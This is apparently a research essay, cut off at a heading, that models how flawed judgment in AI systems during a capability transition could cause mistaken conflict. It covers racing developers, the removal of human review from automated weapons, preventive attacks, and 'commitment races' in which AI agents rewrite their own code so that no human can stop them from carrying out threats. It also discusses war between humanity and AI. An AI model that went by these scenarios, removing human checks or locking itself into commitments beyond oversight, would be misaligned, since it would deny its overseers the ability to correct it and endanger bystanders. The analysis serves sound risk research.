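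Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) find the same dividing line in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their model, civilisation can survive only if the hazard adds up to a finite amount over all future time. In one of their examples, more advanced technology increases the hazard while safeguards reduce it in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows more slowly than 1 + t, the total is finite. If it grows faster than 1 + t and safeguards improve no faster than before, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This limits their more general result that speeding up all technology together usually lowers total risk or leaves it unchanged.

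It's hard to say which side of this line AI conflict would fall on. Gan studies a different danger, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but his scenario shows that correcting a danger might take about as long as the danger takes to arrive. Without new safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario would carry about 57 times the hazard that the regulator allows, so safety research would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. That would take at least 17.2 months, even if the developer put all its computing power into safety, while development at full speed would take 18 months. These figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

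The last row of the table allows for flaws that aren't worth repairing from the agent's point of view. Over a century, the rare errors from these flaws more than double the chance of a mistaken conflict.

The model overstates the danger in some ways. It counts every mistaken conflict, including those from which everyone recovers. If only one in ten did permanent damage, the 13% in the second row would become a 1.4% chance of a permanent loss. A near miss could also prompt the parties to correct themselves faster, which the model leaves out. But the model also assumes that conflicts are independent, which could understate the danger. One conflict could cause others, and a flaw shared by many copies of the same system could produce several at once.

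### Risk that comes with time and risk that comes with change

In the model, danger accumulates with time, but some dangers come with each change and depend little on how long the change takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits this distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, which adds up. The operation carries a much larger risk all at once.

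Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies the distinction to AI development. State risk accumulates with each month that a model of a given capability is in use, because the model has repeated opportunities to do harm. Step risk accumulates with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous however quickly developers do it.

Conflict through misperception could involve both state risk and step risk. Two rivals that keep disputing the same resources run a state risk. Each new generation of systems may add a step risk by upsetting the balance of power and making everyone's estimates of it out of date, and the parties may then test each other's strength. Suppose AI systems pass through ten such steps, and each has a 2% chance of causing a mistaken conflict. The chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, whether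 the ten steps take one year or twenty.

A state risk, which grows with time, could come from one further confrontation a year, each with a 5% chance of mistaken conflict. Combined with the risk from the ten steps, this gives a total of about 26% if the steps take two years and about 50% if they take ten. Moving faster reduces only the state risk. It could also increase the risk at each step if developers had less time for testing, so whether it is better to speed up or slow down depends on which risk is larger and on how haste affects the risk at each step.

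Step risk comes with each step of self-improvement, so it does not fall when the steps happen faster. This undermines one reply to the timing objection, that self-improvement might be so fast that the transition would last only weeks. Ten steps with a 2% risk each carry a total risk of about 18%, even if they all happen within those weeks. The reply is stronger if each step also removes flaws. If the risk starts at 2% and halves with every step, the total over ten steps is only about 4%.

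### Are badly flawed systems too weak to matter?

The timing objection may depend on an unlikely combination of great power and poor judgment. An AI system that badly misjudges its rivals should also be bad at acquiring power, so AI systems may already reason well by the time they can do great harm. This is probably partly true, because general ability helps with both judging rivals and acquiring power.

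People, however, have often combined poor judgement with great destructive power. The leaders who entered the First World War expecting it to be short commanded enormous armies. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments came close to a nuclear war so bad that, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, both would probably have preferred complete surrender. The Center uses the crisis to argue that even superintelligent leaders might have failed to reach a deal, but the crisis also shows that reasoners who are far from ideal can have the power to cause a catastrophe.

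No leader in 1962 had to be clever enough to build a nuclear arsenal, because scientists and institutions had done that for them. An AI system might acquire power in much the same way. A government or company could put it in charge of weapons, networks or money because it was faster or cheaper than the alternatives, without first checking that it was a good judge of its rivals.

The skills needed to cause damage may also improve faster than the judgement needed to avoid a war. A system that designs weapons or breaks into networks can find out quickly whether an attempt worked, but it gets far less feedback on its estimates of who would win a war. Suppose an agent believes that it wins 65% of its fights when it wins only half. After n fights, the standard error of its observed success rate is about 0.5/√n, so it would need about 44 fights before the gap of 15 percentage points amounted to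 two standard errors. It is unlikely to survive that many major wars, though it could learn sooner from simulations or from other agents' experience if these resembled real wars closely enough.

An agent can also do harm without being strong enough to win. Suppose B has only a one in ten chance of winning, but can do 30 worth of damage to A and would itself lose 10 by fighting. A will not accept less than 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60. If B wrongly puts its own chance at 0.6, it will not accept less than 50. These demands add up to more than the 100 at stake, so they fight, and A loses 30 even though it will probably win. If B could do only 1 worth of damage, the fight would hardly matter to A, and the objection would hold in that case.

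In the exposure model, the objection amounts to a claim that AI systems gain destructive power well after their errors start to fall. Suppose the error rate starts at 5% and halves every year, and the systems have two confrontations a year once they can do serious harm. If they gain that power just as errors start to fall, the chance of a mistaken conflict is 13%. The chance is 3.5% if they gain it two years later and about 1 in 7,000 if they gain it ten years later, in which case timing does little to weaken the objection. But if they gain it two years before errors start to fall, the chance is about 29%.

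## How could competition put flawed AI systems into dangerous confrontations?

Competition gives the people who build and use AI systems reasons to hurry, so the systems may gain destructive power before they become less error-prone. A developer may release a system before finding its flaws. A military may take people out of its decisions to keep up with a faster enemy. A government or an AI system may attack a rival because it fears what the rival will become. All of these can happen without misperception, but misperception can make each of them more likely or more harmful.

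### Releasing systems too early

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this haste, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

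Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If one lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e / µ = 1/2, so s = µ / 2e.

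With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team has a 25% chance of success. That chance would be 50% if both chose complete safety, but either team could then gain by cutting safety a little.

More information usually makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, but it has to cut its safety far enough that the second team won't try to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can win only by accepting a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e. With e = 1, a team that leads by 0.5 can keep a safety level of 0.5, while a team that leads by 0.1 can keep only 0.1.

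The formulas in the model give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safer when µ is higher, because skill then matters more than cutting corners, and when enmity is lower. In the third row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, which is an exception to the rule about information.

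Everyone in this model judges the situation correctly, so a race can produce unsafe systems without any misperception. Misjudging a rival can increase the danger. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead cuts its safety to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 90%. A leader that is 0.1 ahead but thinks it is 0.5 ahead keeps its safety at 0.5 and loses to a better-informed rival with a safety level just under 0.4. The chance of disaster is then about 60%, lower than the 90% that accurate beliefs would have produced, but competition gives no team a reason to overestimate its lead.

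The disaster in the model comes from a single AI failing, and the model does not include conflict between AIs. It is still relevant to conflict because competing developers could easily cut tests of how well a system judges its rivals. These tests take time, and ordinary customers would seldom notice their absence. A system could then enter its first serious confrontation with overconfidence that nobody had tested for.

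Governments have rushed weapons into service too. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite the nuclear missiles hurriedly put on alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Only one launch centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could have launched them without authorization. Kempkey and colleagues expect that war could similarly push governments and armed groups towards less reliable AI because they are short of time and resources. They call this plausible but highly conditional, since it depends on how much worse the safer systems perform.

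### A promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, dropped a commitment that had stood against this kind of pressure. Since September 2023 it had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it lacked those measures. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removes the commitment and cites a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy concedes that the situation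 it describes "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement, not all of which concern rivals. First, the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds, which weakened its case for action by others. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, it was "currently not possible" for anyone to meet one of the security standards, which was meant to stop the most capable state hackers.

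The old promise was also weaker than many people had thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that since its second version the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent ones. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, and in November it delayed its next model by at least six weeks. The February change is therefore evidence that a developer would not promise future precautions its rivals might not match, but it is not evidence that Anthropic cut existing ones.

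The racing model supports Anthropic's argument only in part. In the first case in the table, neither team knows any capabilities. If one team publicly binds itself to complete safety, its rival does best by taking more care too, with a safety level of about 0.82. The rival wins two races in three, but the overall chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, and the committed team's own chance of success rises from 25% to 33%.

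This depends on the rival recognising the danger. If the rival wrongly thinks that its AI is safe without precautions, it takes none (s = 0), whatever the other team does. A team committed to complete safety then never wins, and disaster is certain. A team that cuts its safety to one third wins 22% of the time, which lowers the chance of disaster to 93%. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore strongest when competitors misjudge their own systems, but even then, cutting safety to compete with them reduces the risk very little.

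### Taking people out of the decision

A system may go through years of testing and still be dangerous if its owner stops checking what it does. Owners are under pressure to stop because the system reacts faster without checks. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a fight but would lose 50 by fighting, whoever wins, so they normally divide the prize in proportion to their chances. Each has people approve what its automated weapons do. If only A removes this check, its chance of winning rises to 70% because it reacts faster, but there is now a 10% chance that its weapons start a fight by mistake. If both remove it, their chances of winning are even again and the chance of a mistaken fight is 20%. The first number in each cell is A's expected payoff, and the second is B's.

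| | B keeps the check | B removes the check |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the check | 50, 50 | 25, 65 |
| A removes the check | 65, 25 | 40, 40 |

Whatever B does, A gains 15 by removing the check, and the same is true for B. So both remove it and end up with 40 each, instead of the 50 they would each get by keeping it. A side that could bind itself to an automatic response before its rival did might gain even more.

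Removing the check gains each side 20 in a settlement but adds a 10% risk of an accidental fight, so it is worthwhile only if a side would lose less than 200 in a fight. If a side would lose 300, the added risk means an expected loss of 30, and a side that knows this keeps the check. But a side that misperceives its own weapons and puts the risk at 5% expects to lose only 15, so it removes the check.

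Human review also catches misperceptions by machines. Kempkey and colleagues report that US early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and that someone had to assess and rule out each one. An automatic system that judged each alarm correctly 99.9% of the time would have had about a 68% chance of getting at least one wrong, if its errors were independent. People also misjudge alarms, but the people assessing these usually had time to ask for a second source.

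When both sides automate, their systems also respond to each other. Suppose each is programmed to answer an attack with equal force, but overestimates the force of every attack by 10%. After 20 exchanges the attacks are almost seven times as strong as the first, and after 50 they are more than a hundred times as strong. If people take a day to review each response, they have weeks to notice the escalation, but at one exchange a second the whole sequence takes less than a minute.

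The best-documented similar case comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. In a joint report that September, US market regulators traced much of the fall to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, for an investment fund. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

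High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts, then began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program sold faster as trading volume rose, because its rule treated high volume as a sign of plentiful buyers. In fact, the same contracts were mostly circulating among sellers. Better reasoning from the same trading data could have corrected this error, so it closely resembles misperception, although nobody was in a confrontation. The causes are still in dispute. A London trader later pleaded guilty to placing large deceptive orders in the same market, including on that day.

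An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades in individual shares at absurd prices, some as low as a penny.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre has warned of a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate against each other before their governments can intervene. A financial exchange can halt trading and cancel trades, but no equivalent body can halt both sides in a war, and casualties can't be undone. No flash war has been documented, and physical forces are much slower than trading programs because they have to move and reload. Cyber operations are closer to automated trading, since software can attack and respond without moving anything.

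Without a referee, the two sides have to find limits that both recognise. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that wars have stayed limited at conspicuous lines, such as a coast or the first use of nuclear weapons. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if a side thinks its opponent is more likely than not to show restraint too. A side that overestimates its opponent's hostility can turn a war that both would have kept limited into a total one.

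Goldstein doubts that people and AI systems would share enough of these lines, because an AI system might have no civilians, cities or territory. Two AI systems with similar designs might share more of them.

Militaries have so far automated part of the targeting process. According to Kempkey and colleagues, Russia's Lancet drones carry chips that recognise targets in the last phase of flight, and a Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Human reviewers working in parallel could still check that many, about one every 50 seconds, and flagging a target does not mean firing at it. Neither side has fielded fully autonomous swarms, though the war has shortened development cycles from years to months.

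Kempkey and colleagues think it somewhat likely that autonomous weapons and shorter decision times will make wars that draw in great powers more likely to escalate in the near term. They are more confident that the risk will rise than about how much, and they allow that AI could also improve early warning. The Cold War gives some reason for caution about their claim, because none of its dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the superpowers. But if there had been 40 independent proxy wars, each with a 5% risk of escalation, there would still have been a 13% chance that none would escalate. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the record partly to decisions taking hours instead of seconds, and delegating decisions to AI for speed would remove that protection.

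### Attacking before a rival grows

A side run by careful people can still attack because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose A could attack B now with an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, but would lose 20 in the fighting whether or not it won. Attacking is then worth 30. If A waits, B may improve slowly, leaving A with a settlement worth 50, or make a sudden leap, leaving A with only 10. The true chance of a leap is one in eight, so waiting is worth 0.875 × 50 + 0.125 × 10 = 45, and A should wait. But if A puts the chance of a leap at three in four, it expects only 20 from waiting, so it attacks and loses 15 in expected value.

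A would have been right to attack if the chance of a leap really had been three in four, because B could not have bound itself to be generous after a leap. This is Fearon's commitment problem, which can cause conflict without any misperception. Such an attack is hard to distinguish afterwards from one based on misperception, because a successful attack destroys most of the evidence about how far B would have grown. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. Nobody can observe what Iraq would have done with the reactor.

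The fear can also spread to the stronger side. In the example, B expects 55 if there is peace and 30 if A attacks first. If striking first would give B a 60% chance of winning, B would expect 40 from doing so. B should then strike first if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that A will attack. One side can thus have a sound reason to start the war because the other has misjudged growth, or because it mistakenly believes the other has.

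Goldstein applies this reasoning to a war between humanity and AI systems that have roughly human levels of power and goals that conflict with ours. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have little need to bargain. He gives three reasons to expect the balance of power to shift towards the AI systems: their abilities improve predictably with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and the systems may come to improve themselves. Rational parties may be able to adjust their bargain if growth is gradual, but a sudden jump gives them no chance to do so.

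Goldstein assumes that both sides act largely rationally, so most of his argument concerns wars that better reasoning would not prevent. But some of his points describe reasoning that could easily go wrong. He cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who found that leaders of declining states judge how far a rival will eventually get ahead by how fast it is rising. That shortcut would mislead anyone watching an AI system that improved quickly for a few months and then stalled. Goldstein also expects people to underestimate AI systems. Someone who assumes that AI will always be obedient may put humanity's chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to bargain.

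A rival's strength is also harder to measure than usual. A score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into a chance of winning a war, and there are no past wars between people and AI systems to learn from. Two AI systems would face some of the same difficulties in measuring each other. It is reasonable for both sides to be uncertain when measurements are poor, but that uncertainty gives a biased reasoner more room to believe what it is inclined to believe.

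Self-correction could add to the fear, because the improvements that make an AI system less likely to misjudge its rivals may also make it stronger. Goldstein notes that any compromise that lets an AI system improve itself to some extent also lets it gain some power. An agent might therefore attack a rival to stop improvements that would have made the rival safer, especially if it can't tell improvements in judgement from improvements in weapons.

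Beliefs about warfare in general can matter as well as beliefs about a particular rival. Kempkey and colleagues argue that if states come to think AI favours the attacker, each will fear that waiting gives the other an advantage. They have the same concern about civil wars, proxy wars and armed groups, if those involved gain access to capable AI. However, they also report that cheap drones and constant surveillance in Ukraine have made massed armoured assaults extremely costly, which suggests an advantage for the defender. A government that took the same war as proof that attackers win would have misjudged the evidence. Kempkey and colleagues add that arms races do not reliably lead to war and are most dangerous between states that are already rivals, such as the United States and China.

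### Does competition punish unreliable systems?

Competition can also favour safety. Militaries do not want weapons that start wars by accident, and companies do not want agents that start needless disputes with suppliers. Kempkey and colleagues say that the danger of hasty deployment depends partly on how strongly militaries prefer reliable and predictable systems.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the commercial version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and customers, which pushes rivals to copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take an interest. He also calls the race to the bottom "very real". Williams and Freund provide some independent support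 for his view, counting 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. But they worry that these companies will follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments.

Anthropic's delay of a model in November 2026 is another test of the argument. The company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan writes that Anthropic delayed the model's training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to its release. Investors evidently did not punish the delay that morning, but they may not have been rewarding caution, because unconfirmed rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

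Anthropic's plans also suggest that a company will wait less time on its own than it wants developers in general to wait. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic says it will try out a 14-day version by itself.

The pressure for reliability corrects a flaw sooner if the flaw shows often. If an AI agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and mishandles one in a thousand, its owner sees ten failures a day and can demand a better product within a week. If the agent faces two serious confrontations a year and has a 5% chance of mishandling each, its first failure takes ten years on average and may lead to a war. Until then, a competitor with a safer system has little to advertise, because both systems have the same record. In some contests the overconfident system may even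 look better until it fails. Realistic exercises could reveal such flaws earlier, if buyers insisted on them and the system behaved as it would in a real dispute.

Buyers also have good reason to pay for reliability when they suffer from their own systems' mistakes, but much of the damage from a war falls on people who didn't buy the systems. Even after the 2010 market crash, in which traders lost their own money, new protection came from regulators, who approved automatic pauses for individual shares within weeks. They could do so because the market had opened again the next morning.

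## Could early commitments cause conflict after the reasoning flaws are gone?

A mistake made during the transition can cause conflict after the transition ends. An AI system might bind itself to a threat or demand while its judgement is still poor, then have to carry out the threat years later even though its judgement has improved. The argument from self-improvement leaves out this possibility because it rests on the assumption that a flaw is harmless once the agent has repaired it.

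Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that competition could push AI systems to make commitments before they have thought enough, because each gains by binding itself before the others do. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and it will give in to any threat it believes. Reputation usually restrains both habits. For example, a child who hands over lunch money to a bully can expect more bullying. But Kokotajlo thinks the stakes may sometimes be too high, or reputation too weak, for this to matter.

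### Why binding oneself first pays

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose A and B are in a dispute with the same structure. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B stands firm | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A stands firm | −100, −100 | 10, −5 |
| A yields | −5, 10 | 0, 0 |

If A binds itself to stand firm and B finds out in time, B must either stand firm too and lose 100 or yield and lose 5. B yields and A gains 10, which is why, as Kokotajlo puts it, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

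In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If verifying a rival's commitment takes time, both may lock in these incompatible demands before either learns of the other's.

In the Chicken game, let p be the chance that B stands firm. Standing firm then gives A an average of −100p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 110p, while yielding gives it −5p. Standing firm is better if

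10 − 110p > −5p, so p < 10/105, or about 9.5%.

Suppose both agents put this chance at 5%. Each expects to gain 4.5 by standing firm and to lose 0.25 by yielding, so both bind themselves and both lose 100. Each misperceives its rival by assuming that it probably won't bind itself, even though the rival has the same payoffs and the same reasons to do so.

### Why agents stop thinking early

More thought might have prevented the clash, but the race to commit first discourages it. Suppose A can bind itself today or spend a month studying B. If both wait, each is equally likely to be the first to bind itself later, and the other will see this and yield. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 to each, with no risk of a clash. But if A thinks there is only a 5% chance that B is binding itself today, it expects 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5 from binding itself today. B can reason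 the same way, in which case both bind themselves and each loses 100.

Kokotajlo compares this race to the centipede game, in which the players do best together if they keep going, but each gains by stopping just before the other. He expects agents to give some weight to the value of learning more, but he also expects the race to make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best.

An agent can weaken its own position by thinking about a rival. If B can predict that A will work out what B has committed to and then give way, B has a reason to make the commitment. A can avoid this by deciding before it has thought much about B. Kokotajlo therefore uses "first" to mean that an agent commits before it learns about its rival's commitment, not strictly that it commits earlier in time.

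People face similar incentives, but they can rarely bind themselves completely. Kokotajlo points out that an AI system could do so by altering its own code, and that it might find it much easier than a person would to convince others that the change was real. Hammond and colleagues add that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene. This gives owners who want their threats believed a reason to delegate more to AI agents, but delegation also removes the people who might have stopped an agent from carrying out a foolish threat.

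### Two ideas of fairness

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. Neither sets out to exploit anyone, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

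Both standards are reasonable definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In simple cases, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Suppose A and B must divide 100 units of computing capacity, and get nothing if they fail to agree. A gains 1 from every unit, while B gains 1 from each of its first 50 units and nothing from any more. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so it gives each 50 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is 100 for A and 50 for B. A therefore gets about 67 units and B about 33, which is two thirds of the maximum for each.

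If A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and B to the Nash standard, A demands 67 units and B demands 50, which is more than the 100 available. Each counts the other's demand as bullying. If the standards were swapped, they would demand 50 and 33, leaving some units unclaimed. If both could use all 100 units equally well, both standards would recommend an even split. The two systems could therefore pass many tests of fair dealing without anyone noticing that their commitments are incompatible.

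### Which commitments belong to the transition?

The war in this example comes from a reasoning flaw if the systems had good evidence that other agents might use a different standard but failed to consider that possibility. But an agent might have considered it, had good reason to judge it unlikely, and accepted the risk.

Ideally rational agents can clash in the Chicken game too. Suppose both know all the payoffs and neither can see the other's choice. In one equilibrium, each agent stands firm with a probability of about 9.5%. Standing firm and yielding then have the same expected payoff, so neither agent can do better by changing. Both stand firm in about one dispute in 110, even though neither has misjudged anything.

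Self-correction wouldn't prevent those conflicts, so they aren't part of the danger specific to the transition. Only commitments made because of a flaw are part of that danger. In this example the flaw makes a great difference, because two agents that wrongly put the chance at 5% clash every time.

Two agents can end up in a fight even after both have overcome their reasoning flaws. Each may understand that the fight is ruinous and that its earlier self misjudged the odds, but it still can't yield if that earlier self removed the option.

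The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the commitment is permanent. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, model bargainers whose commitments lapse at random. The bargainers start with incompatible demands but reach an agreement once one side's commitment has lapsed, so the conflict is a harmful delay. For example, if two commitments each had a 10% chance of lapsing every month, the first would lapse after about five months on average. That would be soon enough to end a trade dispute, but too late to stop a war that did its worst damage on the first day.

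Permanent commitments can also accumulate. Suppose ten AI systems pass through the transition, and each has a 10% chance of irrevocably binding itself to stand firm because of a reasoning flaw. If only one does so, the others can avoid a fight by yielding to it, though they lose something by yielding. The chance that at least two do so is about 26%, and any two that do will fight if they ever have a dispute. Reducing each system's chance to 5% would lower that figure to about 9%, so even a modest improvement in early judgement could prevent many of these conflicts. These figures assume that the systems err independently.

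### Would capable agents see the problem coming?

Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that AI systems would be too smart to make these commitments, since even a person can see how badly they might turn out. He answers that the race to commit makes agents act early, when they "might not be as smart as us", at least in the relevant ways.

Another answer, given by DiGiovanni in 2023, is that an agent can foresee the danger of an early commitment and still judge it a good gamble. He also distinguishes bargaining from problems in which everyone wants the same result and needs only a way to reach it. More capable agents should get better at solving those shared problems, but in bargaining the obstacle is another agent that wants a different result and may be getting more capable too.

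One popular proposal is that an agent should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose A thinks a prize of 100 should be split equally, B demands 60, and B gets nothing if A refuses. If A accepts with a probability just under five sixths, B gets just under 50 on average, so it would have done slightly better by asking for 50.

DiGiovanni objects that this works only if nearly all agents powerful enough to matter adopt the same policy, or if rivals choose their demands in response to it. A rival that has already bound itself to demand 60 won't respond, and it and A will fight about one time in six. The rival may have avoided learning about A's policy to keep its own demand from depending on A's. DiGiovanni doubts that we can count on very capable agents all settling on the same way of bargaining, because the best way depends on whom an agent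 expects to meet, and agents with different histories may expect different rivals. Agents may also become powerful before they bargain well.

Another reply is that an agent gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. The reply seems weak because the argument could persuade methodical agents as well as careless ones, since committing first does benefit an agent when its rival finds out and yields. An agent could be right about this and wrong only about how many rivals are doing the same, which is a narrower failing than general gullibility. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) studies a different failing, in which language-model agents settle too early on one reading of a task.

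### Commitments that leave room for second thoughts

Agents might not need to rush to commit if they could get the same benefits later. An updateless agent follows the plan that would have looked best from its earlier beliefs, even after learning something that would tempt it to act differently. If rivals know this, they can't make it give way just by committing first. It also doesn't have to decide on every commitment in advance, because it can work out later what a wiser version of its earlier self would have chosen.

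In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin develop this idea for agents that may have overlooked something important. In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that can foresee her plan and chooses its best response. Alice loses 10 in a crash, loses 1 if she alone swerves, and loses nothing if only the predictor swerves. If she plans to drive straight whatever happens, the predictor swerves.

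She then realises that some predictors might drive straight whatever she does. If the chance of this is c, her original plan now loses her 10c on average, while swerving whenever the predictor drives straight loses her 1. An open-minded Alice sets c to the probability she should have given this possibility at the start, had she thought of it, and changes her plan if c is above one in ten. A closed-minded Alice keeps to her original plan and may crash.

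An agent that stays open-minded can be exploited. An ordinary predictor can drive straight on purpose so that Alice thinks of the stubborn kind and swerves. Macé and colleagues show that in general an agent can't both follow the plan its fuller understanding recommends and be safe from this trick. They prefer to accept the risk, but they acknowledge that an agent might still want to close its mind, for instance because others can predict a fixed plan more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment.

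DiGiovanni accepts that this kind of openness could prevent commitments that are bad only because the agent overlooked something. In Kokotajlo's example, a system that had never thought of the other fairness standard could reconsider when it met a rival that used it. But DiGiovanni argues that a more basic problem remains. Each agent still gains by not letting its demand depend on its rival's, so two updateless agents can end up back in a game of Chicken in which neither looks at the other's choice before making its own.

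Conditional commitments face a similar difficulty. Suppose A binds itself to stand firm in the original game, with a clause that it will yield if B has bound itself too. If B has the same clause, both yield and get 0. But if only B leaves out the clause, A yields and B gains 10. If both leave it out, both lose 100. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the agents now race to leave out the clause first. A could instead promise to yield only to a rival with the same clause. B would then have no reason to leave it out, if it learned of A's promise before binding itself.

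### Could superintelligence solve it easily?

An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that the time pressure is mostly imaginary. The post is mainly about artificial superintelligences (ASIs) in distant parts of the universe, which learn about each other only by running simulations. Such an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it simulates its rival.

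The post also proposes a way to keep incompatible demands from causing total destruction. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. The loss is small because the demands overlap only slightly, but it grows quickly with the overlap. Under the same kind of rule, each side would keep only 20% if both demanded 60%, and nothing if both demanded two thirds.

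The post's author soon became less confident, giving the solution a 75% chance of working in a note dated 13 April and reporting a "potentially fatal flaw" three days later. An agent might gain by adding an exception for any rival that had bound itself before it could know about the exception. The exception avoids a fight and can't have encouraged that rival to bind itself. But if agents make such exceptions, they can again benefit from binding themselves blindly. The author still thinks the rule might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

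Even the original argument would provide only limited reassurance about the transition. Rivals on Earth can announce their commitments or act on them, so an agent can't always delay learning about them until it is ready. An early system might also bind its successors to a commitment before any superintelligence can work out a better rule.

### How likely are such commitments?

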